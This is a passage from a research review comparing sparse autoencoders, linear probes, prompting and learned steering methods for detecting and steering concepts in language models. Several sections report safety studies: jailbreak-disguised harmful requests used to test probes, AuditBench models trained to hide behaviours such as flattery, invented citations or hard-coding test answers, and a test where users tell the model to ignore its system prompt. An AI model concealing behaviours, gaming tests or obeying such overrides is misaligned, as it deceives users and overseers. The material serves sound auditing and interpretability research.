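Learning without labels does not fully explain the remaining gap. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, builds a dictionary by clustering. Each activation joins the nearest existing cluster if it is close enough and otherwise starts a new one. Labelled examples are used only to choose a cluster for each concept, just as they are used to choose an SAE latent. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, this method scored 0.937, against 0.911 for the chosen SAE latents and 0.946 for both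 DiffMean and the probe. The 0.937 is the best result from several settings, but four of the five cluster sizes beat the SAE when each cluster was represented by the average of its members. The clustering also used about a thousandth as many tokens as training the SAE.

### What word counts can do

The bag-of-words classifier, a logistic regression on word counts, does about as well as the chosen SAE latents and comes within 0.03 of DiffMean.

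The hard negatives, such as passages about bridge the card game, should have been difficult for a word counter. Wu and colleagues produce them by having a language model list phrases related to the concept, keep those with several meanings, and write passages that use them in an unrelated sense. A word counter can't distinguish the two senses of "bridge" from that word alone, but it can use the surrounding words. A passage about the Golden Gate Bridge is more likely than one about cards to mention San Francisco or the bay.

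Wu and colleagues attribute the result to statistical biases in text written by language models. For example, when told to work a concept into an answer, GPT-4o mini may name it outright and surround it with obvious related words. The positives and ordinary negatives also have different authors, which may make them easier to tell apart. This would help less with the hard negatives, because a language model was prompted to write those too.

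A high AUROC on AxBench is therefore weak evidence that a method has found how a model represents a concept, because a classifier that uses only word counts can score nearly as high. The test with 1% positives is more informative. Bag of words falls from 0.89 to 0.53 on this test, while DiffMean falls only to 0.75, so activations seem to carry information that word counts miss. Prompting, in which a language model rates the passage from 0 to 2, falls to 0.48. Having only three possible ratings leaves little room to set a stricter threshold when positives become rare.

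### Adding SAE probes to a toolkit

AxBench uses only one SAE latent per concept, and several together might do better. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tests this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, most of them from existing datasets. The tasks include recognising front-page headlines, ungrammatical sentences and places in Italy.

Every classifier started from Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token of each text, taken from layer 20, where the baselines worked best. The SAE probes were logistic regressions trained on the 16 or 128 SAE latents whose averages differed most between the two classes. Five baselines used the raw activation: logistic regression, logistic regression after PCA, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The researchers hoped that a classifier would overfit less with a few meaningful latents than with thousands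 of raw numbers, especially when training data are poor.

Kantamneni and colleagues mainly measure how much SAE probes help someone who already has the baselines. For each task, this person picks the method that scores best on validation data and uses it on the test data. The researchers compare the test scores with and without SAE probes among the options. Adding an option can lower the test score, because a probe may score best on the validation data by luck and then do badly on the test data.

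With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes won the validation round on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding them slightly lowered the average test score. Kantamneni and colleagues expected little benefit here, so they made the conditions harder:

- **Scarce data:** They reduced the training set in steps from 1,024 examples to two.
- **Class imbalance:** They varied the share of positives from 5% to 95%.
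- **Label noise:** They flipped up to half of the training labels. Validation labels were then wrong too, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.
- **Distribution shift:** They trained on one kind of text and tested on another for eight tasks, for example by translating the test examples or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any level of the first three conditions, and they usually did worse than logistic regression under distribution shift. For example, one latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 on French translations. It responded less to the phrase in each of 15 other languages than in English, and did not respond to the French at all. The latent responds mostly to an English phrase, rather than to the concept suggested by its label,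 "mentions of living rooms".

Sparse autoencoders had one partial success with noisy labels. A single latent that responds to ungrammatical text disagreed with many labels in CoLA, a grammar dataset, and was often right. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences and rejected a quarter of the labels. The latent clearly beat logistic regression on the wrongly labelled examples, but the two had about the same accuracy overall, so the latent must have been worse on the correctly labelled ones. Logistic regression could also identify many of the bad labels.

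The results of these comparisons depend heavily on the baseline. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes that take each latent's highest value over a whole text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6% against baselines that read only the last token. The share fell to 8.7% when they added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that another positive result on Gemma also relied on last-token baselines. They don't think this explains the whole disagreement, because the studies also differ in data and latent selection.

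Among eight SAE designs released between 2023 and 2024, newer ones scored slightly higher on probing, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. A summary post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, calls the study's results "substantially more negative" than those the same team had posted a few months earlier. SAEBench has since adopted a version of the probing test, which *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found to be the most reliable of the SAE metrics it examined.

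### Harmful intent and unfamiliar jailbreaks

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAEs on a safety task and published the results in a March 2025 post, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They trained probes at layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B to detect whether a user wants help with something harmful. A request still counted as harmful if a jailbreak had made the model willing to answer it.

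The training set of 4,046 prompts combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca. Smith and colleagues disguised some of the harmful requests with four jailbreaks. They also turned some harmful-looking text into innocuous prompts, for instance by asking only how many words it contained. The out-of-distribution set had 3,850 prompts from different datasets, with two new jailbreaks and new innocuous tasks such as repeating the text in capitals. A probe that had only learned to recognise dangerous words or a familiar jailbreak should have failed on this second set.

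An ordinary linear probe got an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and above 0.999 on the new data. The best single SAE latent couldn't fit the training set. Probes on about 20 latents fit it and did nearly perfectly on fresh prompts of the same kind, but they were clearly worse on the new jailbreaks and datasets. The team had predicted the opposite, that a few meaningful latents would carry over better than thousands of raw numbers.

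One possible cause was that GemmaScope's SAEs had never been trained on the model's own chat responses. Smith and colleagues trained them further on such data, but this closed only about half the gap. They also trained linear probes on x̂, the SAE's reconstruction of the activation. On familiar kinds of prompts, these probes scored only 0.002 lower than probes trained on the original activation, but on new kinds they scored 0.048 lower. The reconstruction evidently lacks some of the information that a probe needs to generalise.

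The SAE helped the team prepare the test. One of the latents that best separated the original datasets seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes. The linear probe might have generalised less well without that cleaning, so the comparison somewhat understates the SAE's usefulness.

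The team decided to make basic SAE research a lower priority and to work on other things, including comparisons between versions of a model and models deliberately trained to deceive. The team wrote that the probing results were "not enough to pivot on their own". Other negative results, including those from AxBench and from Kantamneni and colleagues, and the scarcity of convincing successes also influenced the decision. The team still recommends SAEs for exploring unexplained behaviour, and doesn't advise everyone to stop working on them.

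Sam Marks, who had worked on circuits made of SAE latents, objected in an exchange about the post that such experiments don't test whether an SAE has decomposed activations correctly. Even with a perfect SAE, a probe restricted to a few latents might generalise no better than an ordinary one. The DeepMind authors concede much of this in the post, saying they are no longer sure that an ideal SAE should outperform an ordinary probe. One of them replied to Marks that people need to detect harmful intent, so a large performance gap still counts against SAEs as a practical tool, whatever its cause.

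### What later work changed

Later work hasn't overturned either result, although it has made the findings on unfamiliar data look less general.

An SAE could work properly and still lose to a probe if the concept being tested, such as "harmful intent", isn't one that the model itself uses. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) rules this out by using artificial activations built from known features, so the detector's target is always a real feature. Probes reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the most common features, while the best SAE design peaked at about 0.88, so at least part of the gap must come from the SAEs.

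Another experiment raises doubts about how much training an SAE improves probes built on its latents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with an encoder or decoder frozen at random values came within 3–8% of fully trained ones when probes could use five latents. A large dictionary contains many directions, and some will be useful to a probe by chance. This may also explain part of the improvement on AxBench when researchers use labelled data to choose the latent.

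Results on unfamiliar data are more mixed. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) trained probes to detect whether a question is answerable and tested them on four other datasets. Probes on the residual stream beat probes on SAE features on the original kind of data, but neither was consistently better on the others. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear probes and SAEs both fail when familiar concepts appear in new combinations, at least when there are more concepts than dimensions. The linear probe's near-perfect score on harmful intent may therefore be partly due to the task.

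The clearest win for SAE probes comes from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. In 2025 it worked with the Japanese technology company Rakuten to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to an AI agent. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes training probes on synthetic messages, to avoid using customers' private data, and testing them on real ones. SAE probes found more of the personal data in the real messages than probes on raw activations. They also beat probes that learn which tokens to attend to, and Rakuten put the SAE probes into use.

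Goodfire was surprised by this and suggests several reasons. The shift from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than in earlier tests, and the probes had to classify each token instead of a whole prompt. Many messages were in Japanese, and on English text alone the SAE probes had no advantage. The SAE had only eight times as many latents as the activation has dimensions, while earlier work mostly used 32 times as many. With fewer latents, an SAE may split concepts less finely and so avoid latents as narrow as the one for "living room". A small language model fine-tuned for the task still matched the SAE probes at finding the exact boundaries of each item, and beat them when finding half of an item was enough.

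## Were the tests fair to sparse autoencoders?

The tests were only partly fair. AxBench relied on poor labels for its sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and on many latents that have little effect on what a model writes. Researchers have since raised SAE steering scores substantially by choosing latents more carefully. Some of the increase comes from easier concepts or more lenient scoring, though, and SAEs still do worse than prompting. Other researchers object that the benchmarks test the wrong thing, because SAEs are better suited to discovering concepts that nobody has named yet.

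### Labels and mismatched models

AxBench took its concepts and its SAE latents from the same Neuronpedia lists, where GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini had written most of the labels. A wrong label hurts only the SAE's results. Suppose a latent labelled "bridges" really responds to the word "span". DiffMean learns a direction for bridges from new texts about them, while the SAE is still tested with its latent for "span". Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the poor SAE results partly reflect the limits of automatic labelling, and they suggest repeating the test with better labels.

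Using labelled data to choose latents instead closed most of the gap in detection but didn't improve steering. Either something else is wrong in steering, or detection accuracy is the wrong way to choose a latent for it.

Another objection is that AxBench steers the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B with SAEs trained on the base model. Wu and colleagues used these because nobody had released SAEs for the tuned model. For Gemma-2-9B they used SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned model, so SAEs should have done better there if the mismatch mattered much. The SAEs' average steering score was 0.164 on the 2B model and 0.166 on the 9B model, and their detection was worse on the 9B model. The two models have different concept lists and dictionary sizes, which could hide a small effect, but SAEs clearly fail without the mismatch too.

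How the activation was edited doesn't seem to be the main problem either. When Wu and colleagues clamped the latent instead of adding its direction, the average steering score was 0.088, about half the score from adding the direction.

### Is prompting a fair rival?

Jørgensen and Hansen write that the prompting baseline "can seem unfair" because developers trained the model to follow instructions. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) also attribute prompting's success to instruction tuning, which teaches models to do tasks like working a named concept into an answer.

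Whether this is unfair depends on what the test is for. Someone who wants a chatbot to mention a bridge has no reason to care why prompting works so well, and Jørgensen and Hansen agree that the comparison matters for most practical uses. But prompting's score is irrelevant to a researcher who wants to know whether a latent really represents bridges, because a prompt can make a model talk about bridges without revealing anything about the latent.

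For that researcher, the natural comparisons are DiffMean and ReFT-r1, which edit activations in the same way as an SAE. Both beat SAEs on AxBench, so leaving out prompting would help the case for ReFT-r1 more than the case for SAEs.

DiffMean and ReFT-r1 do have their own advantage, because they use labelled examples. But these examples are very cheap, and when Wu and colleagues varied ReFT-r1's training set from 6 to 144 examples, its performance levelled off beyond a certain number. When someone can already name the concept, an SAE gains little from not needing labelled data.

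### Latents that respond and latents that influence

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) uses two scores to separate latents that detect a concept from latents that influence what the model writes.

Both scores start from a list of 20 tokens for each latent. The list comes from the logit lens, a technique that passes the latent's decoder direction straight to the model's final step, which converts activations into scores for every token in the vocabulary. The 20 highest-scoring tokens are the ones the latent would promote most if its direction reached the output unchanged.

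The input score measures whether the latent responds to those same tokens. Arad and colleagues collect 20 to 100 sentences that activate the latent strongly and find the token with the highest activation in each. The score is the share of these tokens that are on the list.

The output score measures whether the latent makes the model write them. The model reads the neutral opening "In my experience," while the researchers amplify the latent strongly. They then find the listed token that now ranks highest among the model's predictions, and calculate:

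P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

Here r is the token's rank, p is its probability and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the latent amplified minus P without amplification. Any token with a substantial probability ranks near the top of a very large vocabulary, so the bracket is close to 1 and the score is roughly the probability of the best listed token. Computing the score requires no examples of the concept and takes about six seconds per latent.

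One latent in layer 8 of the model responds to the word "primary". It has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. When the researchers amplify it strongly, the model writes "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". The latent seems to pass information about what the model has just read to later layers. A latent in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its list consists of forms of "hair". When the researchers amplify it by a suitable amount, the model continues "She saw a" by describing a girl whose hair is a mess.

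In a sample of 100 latents from every layer of both Gemma models, high input scores were common in the first half of the layers and high output scores in the last third. Few latents had both. This helps explain why choosing latents that detect concepts well did not improve steering for Wu and colleagues.

Arad and colleagues first tested the output score by counting listed tokens in steered text. Removing latents with scores below 0.9 roughly doubled the count, while removing the same number at random made no significant difference. This test is somewhat circular, because the count and the output score use the same list. AxBench provides a more independent test:

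| Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, as Wu and colleagues reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The authors describe this as a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods. But the scores had already risen before the authors applied any filter, and at layer 31 that earlier rise makes up three-quarters of the total increase. The filter alone raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31.

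Arad and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered scores rose because their sample of instructions was different or because LLM judges are unstable. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a different order of averaging. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the three ratings for each response, then averages over responses. Arad and colleagues average each rating over five responses, then take the harmonic mean. Suppose one response is all about the bridge and ignores the omelette, and is rated 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 2 for fluency. Another does the reverse and is rated 0, 2 and 2. AxBench gives both responses 0. Averaging first gives 1, 1 and 2, for a score of 1.2. This order never produces a lower score than AxBench's, and it raises the score most when the responses fail in different ways.

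The scores for ReFT-r1 and the other methods in the table come from the original paper, so those methods didn't benefit from any of these changes. The claim that filtered SAEs beat every other activation method at layer 31 therefore isn't based on a fair comparison. At layer 20, SAEs reach 87% of ReFT-r1's score. Arad and colleagues say that SAEs reach 90.7% of the best competing method's score, but they use the score for LoRA, which is lower than ReFT-r1's.

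Each AxBench concept comes with one latent, so when the filter removes a latent for its low output score, it also removes the concept from the average. DiffMean and ReFT-r1 had to steer towards all 500 concepts. The filter is still a useful way to tell in advance which latents are worth steering with, and it takes fairly little compute.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) points to another weakness in choosing latents by their scores alone. An SAE often splits one concept among several latents. Latents whose directions are similar to a probe's direction for the concept tend to steer about as well as the top-scoring latents, so using only the top-scoring ones may leave out useful parts of the concept.

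### Do interpretable latents steer better?

If bad labels were the only problem, SAEs whose latents are easier to label should steer better. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), using 90 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B. The SAEs covered five designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to 820 active latents per token.

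They measured interpretability with a method from SAEBench. A language model describes a latent from examples and then predicts which new passages will activate it, and the score is the share of correct predictions. They followed AxBench for steering, with 100 latents per SAE. They then compared the SAEs' rankings on interpretability and steering using Kendall's τ, the share of SAE pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

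Over all 4,005 pairs of SAEs, the rank correlation (τ) between interpretability and steering performance was 0.30. Excluding ties, the more interpretable SAE in a pair also steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs (τ = 0.54) and absent or slightly negative among those with more than 500 active latents.

Wang and colleagues also propose their own way of choosing latents. They run the model with and without a latent amplified and compare this quantity for the k most likely next tokens:

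C = −(1/k) Σ log p_j

Latents that change C the most are the candidates for steering. The authors interpret a lower C as a more confident prediction, but a more confident prediction can have a higher C. With k = 2, probabilities of 50% and 50% give a C of 0.69, while 99% and 1% give 2.31. This doesn't affect which latents they choose, because they use only the size of the change.

| Average steering score | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
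|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in C | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

These figures partly support Arad and colleagues, since selecting by output score raised the average by 70 to 80% on all three models. But on Gemma-2-9B the result was 0.255, less than half the 0.546 that they reported at the same layer. It is also below DiffMean's AxBench score of 0.322 at that layer, although the SAEs and concepts differ. Choosing better latents clearly helps, but the changed test seems to account for much of the high absolute scores.

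The new rule's advantage is probably somewhat inflated. Wang and colleagues formed several groups of latents for each SAE, measured how well each group steered, and kept the best. They report an average improvement of 52.5% over the output score, but the improvement calculated from the averages in the table is about 30%. The larger figure may come from averaging the percentage gains of individual SAEs.

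They also conclude that the link between interpretability and steering disappears once they select the best latents, with τ falling to −0.07. However, they calculated this second τ using the percentage improvement from selection, not the steering score after it. SAEs that steered badly at first have more room to improve in percentage terms, and the less interpretable SAEs tended to steer badly at first. The result therefore gives little evidence about whether interpretable latents steer better after selection.

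### Labels from Stack Exchange

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the language model's labels with labels from people. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, including law, cooking, physics and sports. Users tag their posts on these forums with topics such as "baseball", and the researchers looked for latents that were active in posts with a particular tag.

For each post, they measure the share of tokens on which a latent is active. If the share is above a threshold, the latent counts as predicting the tag. They try 19 thresholds and keep the best score on an adjusted version of F1:

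score = 2TP / (2TP + w × FP + FN)

TP is the number of tagged posts that the latent flags, FP the number of untagged posts it flags, and FN the number of tagged posts it misses. The weight w is set as if only one post in a thousand had each tag. For a tag on 1% of posts, w is about 10, so one wrongly flagged post counts as much as ten missed posts. This favours latents that are active through much of a post on the topic and rarely active elsewhere.

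They drop tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with output scores below 0.001, then keep the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. They steer the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B at layers 17 and 32 by clamping. They developed the method on layer 32 with seven of the forums, and kept layer 17 and the other four forums out of the tuning. This precaution is useful because they adjusted the settings by hand to improve the concept rating.

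Tags from several forums gave steering scores close to AxBench's LoRA score on this model, which is around 0.6. Prompting with the same tags still scored higher overall. The gap between SAEs and prompting mostly closed on the concept rating alone, so much of the remaining overall gap must come from damage to fluency or to the answer itself. The authors describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" and think it is more useful for research than for products.

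In a control, 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia labels scored about as badly as in AxBench, so clamping and the new range of strengths can't explain the improvement by themselves. Removing the output score from the selection made only a modest difference. The selected latents also steered better than random ones when both kept their original Neuronpedia labels, so the method apparently finds latents that are easier to steer with, as well as giving them better labels.

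The comparison with LoRA is much weaker. Wu and colleagues fixed their 500 concepts first and then tested every method on them. Jørgensen and Hansen started with a large set of tags and kept only those that some latent matched well. The LoRA figure comes from AxBench's original concepts, at other layers. Prompting scored higher on the tags than on Neuronpedia labels, which suggests that the tags are easier concepts and that LoRA might have scored higher on them too. A fair test would train LoRA, DiffMean and ReFT-r1 on the same tagged posts, since choosing latents this way also requires labelled data.

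Jørgensen and Hansen also misdescribe how AxBench set its steering factors. Wu and colleagues state that they chose the factor "independently for every concept", but Jørgensen and Hansen say AxBench applied a single value to all latents, and present their own separate choice for each latent as a difference. The procedures actually differ in the amount of data used. Jørgensen and Hansen repeatedly split 20 instructions into 15 for choosing the factor and five for scoring, while AxBench had five for each purpose. The additional data should make the choice more reliable, but it seems unlikely to triple a score.

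They also looked for errors by the LLM judge. In a small trial, Danish bachelor's students gave some higher ratings than GPT-4o mini did, but the trial showed no clear bias for or against any steering method. The authors print four responses that they think the judge wrongly gave a 0 for the concept. In one, the latent's label is "training" and the model draws a house out of the word "hypertrophy", the growth of muscle. In another, the label is "cavalry" and the model explains that a horse is ready to eat.

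Three of these four responses also got a 0 for fluency or for following the instruction, so a better concept rating would not have raised their overall score above 0. Only the cavalry response would have scored higher, and a hungry horse is a doubtful example of cavalry. The judge may well be too strict about related ideas, which could lower scores for SAEs more than for methods trained on the exact concept, but these examples don't show that this strictness changed the result.

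The improvement may also be specific to Gemma. With another set of public SAEs, Jørgensen and Hansen couldn't steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

### Discovering concepts instead of using known ones

Peng and colleagues accept most of the negative results but think they come from the wrong kind of task. Detection and steering start with a concept someone has already named, while in other work the researcher hopes to discover concepts. They argue that SAEs are especially good at discovery because an SAE produces a long list of candidate concepts without being told what to look for.

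Their main example is a study of news headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, picked the latents that best predicted how many readers engaged with each one, and had a language model label those latents. The labels became hypotheses, such as that headlines mentioning a certain topic attract more readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic modelling, word counts or asking a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful. Rajiv Movva, who co-led the position paper, also led that study.

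Peng and colleagues also cite work on how a language model writes rhymes. When the first line ended in "grab it", a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme. Researchers could hardly have trained a probe to find this without already suspecting that the model was representing "rabbit" at that point.

Peng and colleagues argue that unreliable latents do less harm in discovery, because researchers can check each concept afterwards. If a latent leads them to suspect that questions attract readers, for example, they can mark which headlines are questions and test the idea without the SAE. This is a good reply to the worry about false alarms, but it doesn't help with concepts that the SAE misses or that a bad label hides, since nobody will think to check those.

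The distinction fits the published results, but Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing them. They acknowledge that some people consider known concepts more important, and that SAEs may yet become competitive on those concepts. The rhyming example shows that SAEs can find something unexpected, but without a comparison to another discovery method, it doesn't show that they are the best way to do so.

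### A test of discovery on models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide a direct comparison in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Some learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents that described it. Further training made the models less likely to disclose their hidden behaviours.

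An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questions a model and makes ten guesses about the model's behaviour. The agent succeeds if another language model judges any of the guesses correct. The agent can always chat with the model, and in each condition it gets one additional tool. Sheshadri and colleagues ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The SAE tool helped little on any type of model. The best tool raised this success rate to 58.0% without reading activations. A helper model wrote varied opening texts, and the target model continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

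SAEs did help in one case. A model trained on documents was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the SAE, which had shown latents about AI governance and criticism of government. But two of the prompting tools succeeded in 15 runs, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words, succeeded in 14.

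The results depend on the agent as well as the SAE. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The SAE tool returned a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent went on asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may make better use of such clues.

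The SAE tool was also quite limited. It reported latents from 50 generic prompts, while the agent could give the best prompting tools a hint about what to explore. Generic prompts may never activate a latent for a behaviour that appears only in discussions of particular laws. The SAEs were also made for the original Llama model, so their dictionaries may not contain what the later training added. All the results in the main comparison come from this one base model, and the researchers deliberately trained each behaviour into it. Such behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop by accident.

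AuditBench still weakens the general claim that SAEs are the right tool for unknown concepts, since simple prompting was better at finding them. It conflicts less with the headline study than it might seem, because the researchers in that study could use reader numbers for every headline to pick out the few latents that mattered. The agent in AuditBench got a list of active latents with nothing to indicate which were related to the hidden behaviour.

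## Do newer steering methods beat prompting, even on concepts they were not trained on?

Some newer steering methods beat prompting on AxBench's score. One of them, FLAS, also beats it on concepts it was not trained on, by a wide margin on Gemma-2-2B and a negligible one on Gemma-2-9B. But the only damage AxBench measures is to the answer itself. In broader tests by Yang and colleagues, every activation steering method that beat prompting at adding concepts also did more harm than prompting.

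### Learning from pairs of answers

ReFT-r1 learns its direction by making responses that contain the concept more probable. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, train on preferences instead, as developers do when they tune a model to follow instructions. Their method, RePS, uses 72 pairs of responses per concept. Both responses in a pair answer the same instruction x, but only one, y⁺, contains the concept. With steering on, training tries to increase this quantity:

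Δ₊ = (β / |y⁺|) log P(y⁺ | x) − (1 / |y⁻|) log P(y⁻ | x)

Here y⁻ is the ordinary response and |y| is a response's length in tokens. The weight β is at least 1, and it grows when the unsteered model assigns y⁺ a much lower probability than y⁻. For example, an answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in response to a programming question would get a large β. An older preference method, BiPO, keeps the steered model close to the unsteered one, which makes such unlikely answers hard to learn. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, BiPO scored 0.173 and RePS scored 0.606.

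RePS also trains the same direction in reverse. It removes the concept from the activation and rewards the model for preferring y⁻:

h′ = h − (ReLU(h · w) / ‖w‖²) w

In the earlier bridge example, steering produced (4, 4, 2), which had a reading of 5.6. Subtracting 5.6w leaves (0.64, −0.48, 2), with a reading of 0.

A single RePS vector beat prompting at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, by 0.756 to 0.698, but lost at AxBench's other three sites. It also lost on two larger models, by 1.230 to 1.486 on Gemma-3-12B and 1.269 to 1.547 on Gemma-3-27B. Preference training accounts for only part of RePS's improvement over ReFT-r1. Wu, Yu and colleagues also trained a vector without preference training, using randomly varied steering factors and a careful search for good settings. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, it scored 0.788, compared with 0.630 for ReFT-r1 and 0.892 for RePS, so better tuning seems to explain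 more than half of the improvement.

Steering in the reverse direction can also keep a concept out of the text. Prompting did this better under normal conditions, scoring 1.447 compared with 1.100 for RePS at the same site. RePS did better when users told the model to ignore its system prompt. In that test, which used 20 simple rules as concepts, RePS scored 0.734 on Gemma-3-27B and prompting scored at most 0.275.

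### Copying what a prompt does to activations

*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) measures how a prompt, like steering, changes a model's activations. Heyman and Vandeputte take a response that a model wrote under a steering prompt, run the model over it with and without that prompt, and use the difference in activations as the prompt's effect on each token. When they prompted Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic, the effect was strong on some tokens and almost absent on others, whereas ordinary steering applies the same strength to every token.

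Their method, PSR, lets the strength depend on the activation:

h′ = h + α λ(h) w, where λ(h) = ReLU(g · h + b)

The vector g and the number b are learned along with w. Suppose g is (0, 0, 1) and b is −1. A token with activation (1, 0, 2) gets λ = 1 and is steered at full strength, while a token with activation (1, 0, 0.5) gets λ = 0 and is not steered.

In the version that did best on AxBench, training minimizes the difference between the steered and prompted activations. In another version, training makes the prompted response more probable, as in ReFT-r1. Heyman and Vandeputte apply either version in one layer (S-PSR) or in all layers (A-PSR). A-PSR scored 0.871 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.120 on Gemma-2-9B at AxBench's layer-20 sites, where prompting scored 0.731 and 1.075.

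Most of the gain on the 9B model comes from copying the prompt's activations and from steering in every layer. Varying the strength by token is not the main reason for the improvement. When Heyman and Vandeputte trained constant vectors in all layers to copy the prompted activations, the vectors scored 0.783 and 1.053. In a single layer of the 9B model, the constant vector did as well as the variable one, scoring 0.903 against 0.900.

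PSR can outperform the prompting it copies partly because it has a strength setting that AxBench tunes, which a prompt lacks. On AxBench, the example responses also come from a stronger model than the one being steered. Heyman and Vandeputte found that A-PSR's lead came from putting more of the concept into the text, but on the 2B model its answers were noticeably less relevant to the question.

Steering did less well on IFEval, a test of formatting rules and similar instructions. The best steering method narrowly lost to prompting on Phi-3-mini, won on Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, and lost by 14 percentage points on Gemma-2-9B. Some of these rules contain a number, such as how many sections to write, which a single vector per type of rule can't convey. Adding PSR to a prompt beat the prompt alone on all four models, with some loss of coherence on most of them. On Gemma-2-9B, accuracy rose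 from 85.7% to 93.1%.

Neither RePS nor PSR can handle a held-out concept, because each needs example responses for a concept to learn what to add to the activation. A language model can easily write these examples, but every new concept still requires its own training run.

### Turning a description into an edit

HyperSteer and FLAS avoid this because each trains a single network to compute the edit from a description, including descriptions that were not in its training data.

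*HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) builds this network from a copy of the Gemma model with some later layers removed. The copy reads a description such as "references to Java interfaces and their implementations", and a small final network converts its last activation into a steering vector. Training uses about 16,000 concepts from the same collection of SAE labels as AxBench's, with 72 example responses each, and teaches the network to produce vectors that make those responses more probable. Because the network uses the same weights for every concept, it can learn how descriptions in general relate to useful directions.

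The vector works better when it also depends on the user's request. On held-out concepts with Gemma-2-2B, the network scored 0.373 when it read only the description, 0.480 when it also read the request, and 0.608 when it read Gemma's activations on the request in place of the request's text. This last version beat ReFT-r1, which scored 0.509 even though it was trained on each concept it was tested on. The network's held-out score rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training concepts.

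HyperSteer still adds one vector to every token of a response. FLAS, which Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, introduced in May 2026, moves each token's activation separately and in several small steps:

h_{k+1} = h_k + (T/N) v(h_k, t_k, c)

Here c is the description, N is the number of steps, T sets the total strength, and t_k = kT/N measures how far the process has gone. The function v is a network about the size of one extra transformer layer. It takes the description and the earlier tokens as input and outputs a direction for the next step. Jin and colleagues use T = 2 and N = 3. If v always returned the same vector w, the three steps would add 2w in total, which is ordinary steering with α = 2. But v's output can change direction as the activation moves, so the path can bend.

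During training, T varies randomly between 0.5 and 2, which lets users adjust the strength afterwards. A penalty makes v less likely to move activations the same way for different concepts.

On held-out concepts, FLAS scored 0.837 on the 2B model with one step, 1.015 with three steps, and 1.020 with ten. The score dropped to 0.109 when the network had no access to the description. The total edits to different tokens in the same text had an average cosine similarity of only 0.29, whereas identical edits would have a similarity of 1. Heyman and Vandeputte's PSR varies only the strength by token, so FLAS makes a more flexible change than PSR does in any one layer. This flexibility slows generation, with each token taking 52% longer on the 2B model and 39% longer on the 9B model.

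| Method (layer 20) | Accepts a new concept? | 2B, trained concepts | 2B, held-out concepts | 9B, trained concepts | 9B, held-out concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Yes | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| RePS, one vector | No | 0.606 | – | 0.892 | – |
| A-PSR | No | 0.871 | – | 1.120 | – |
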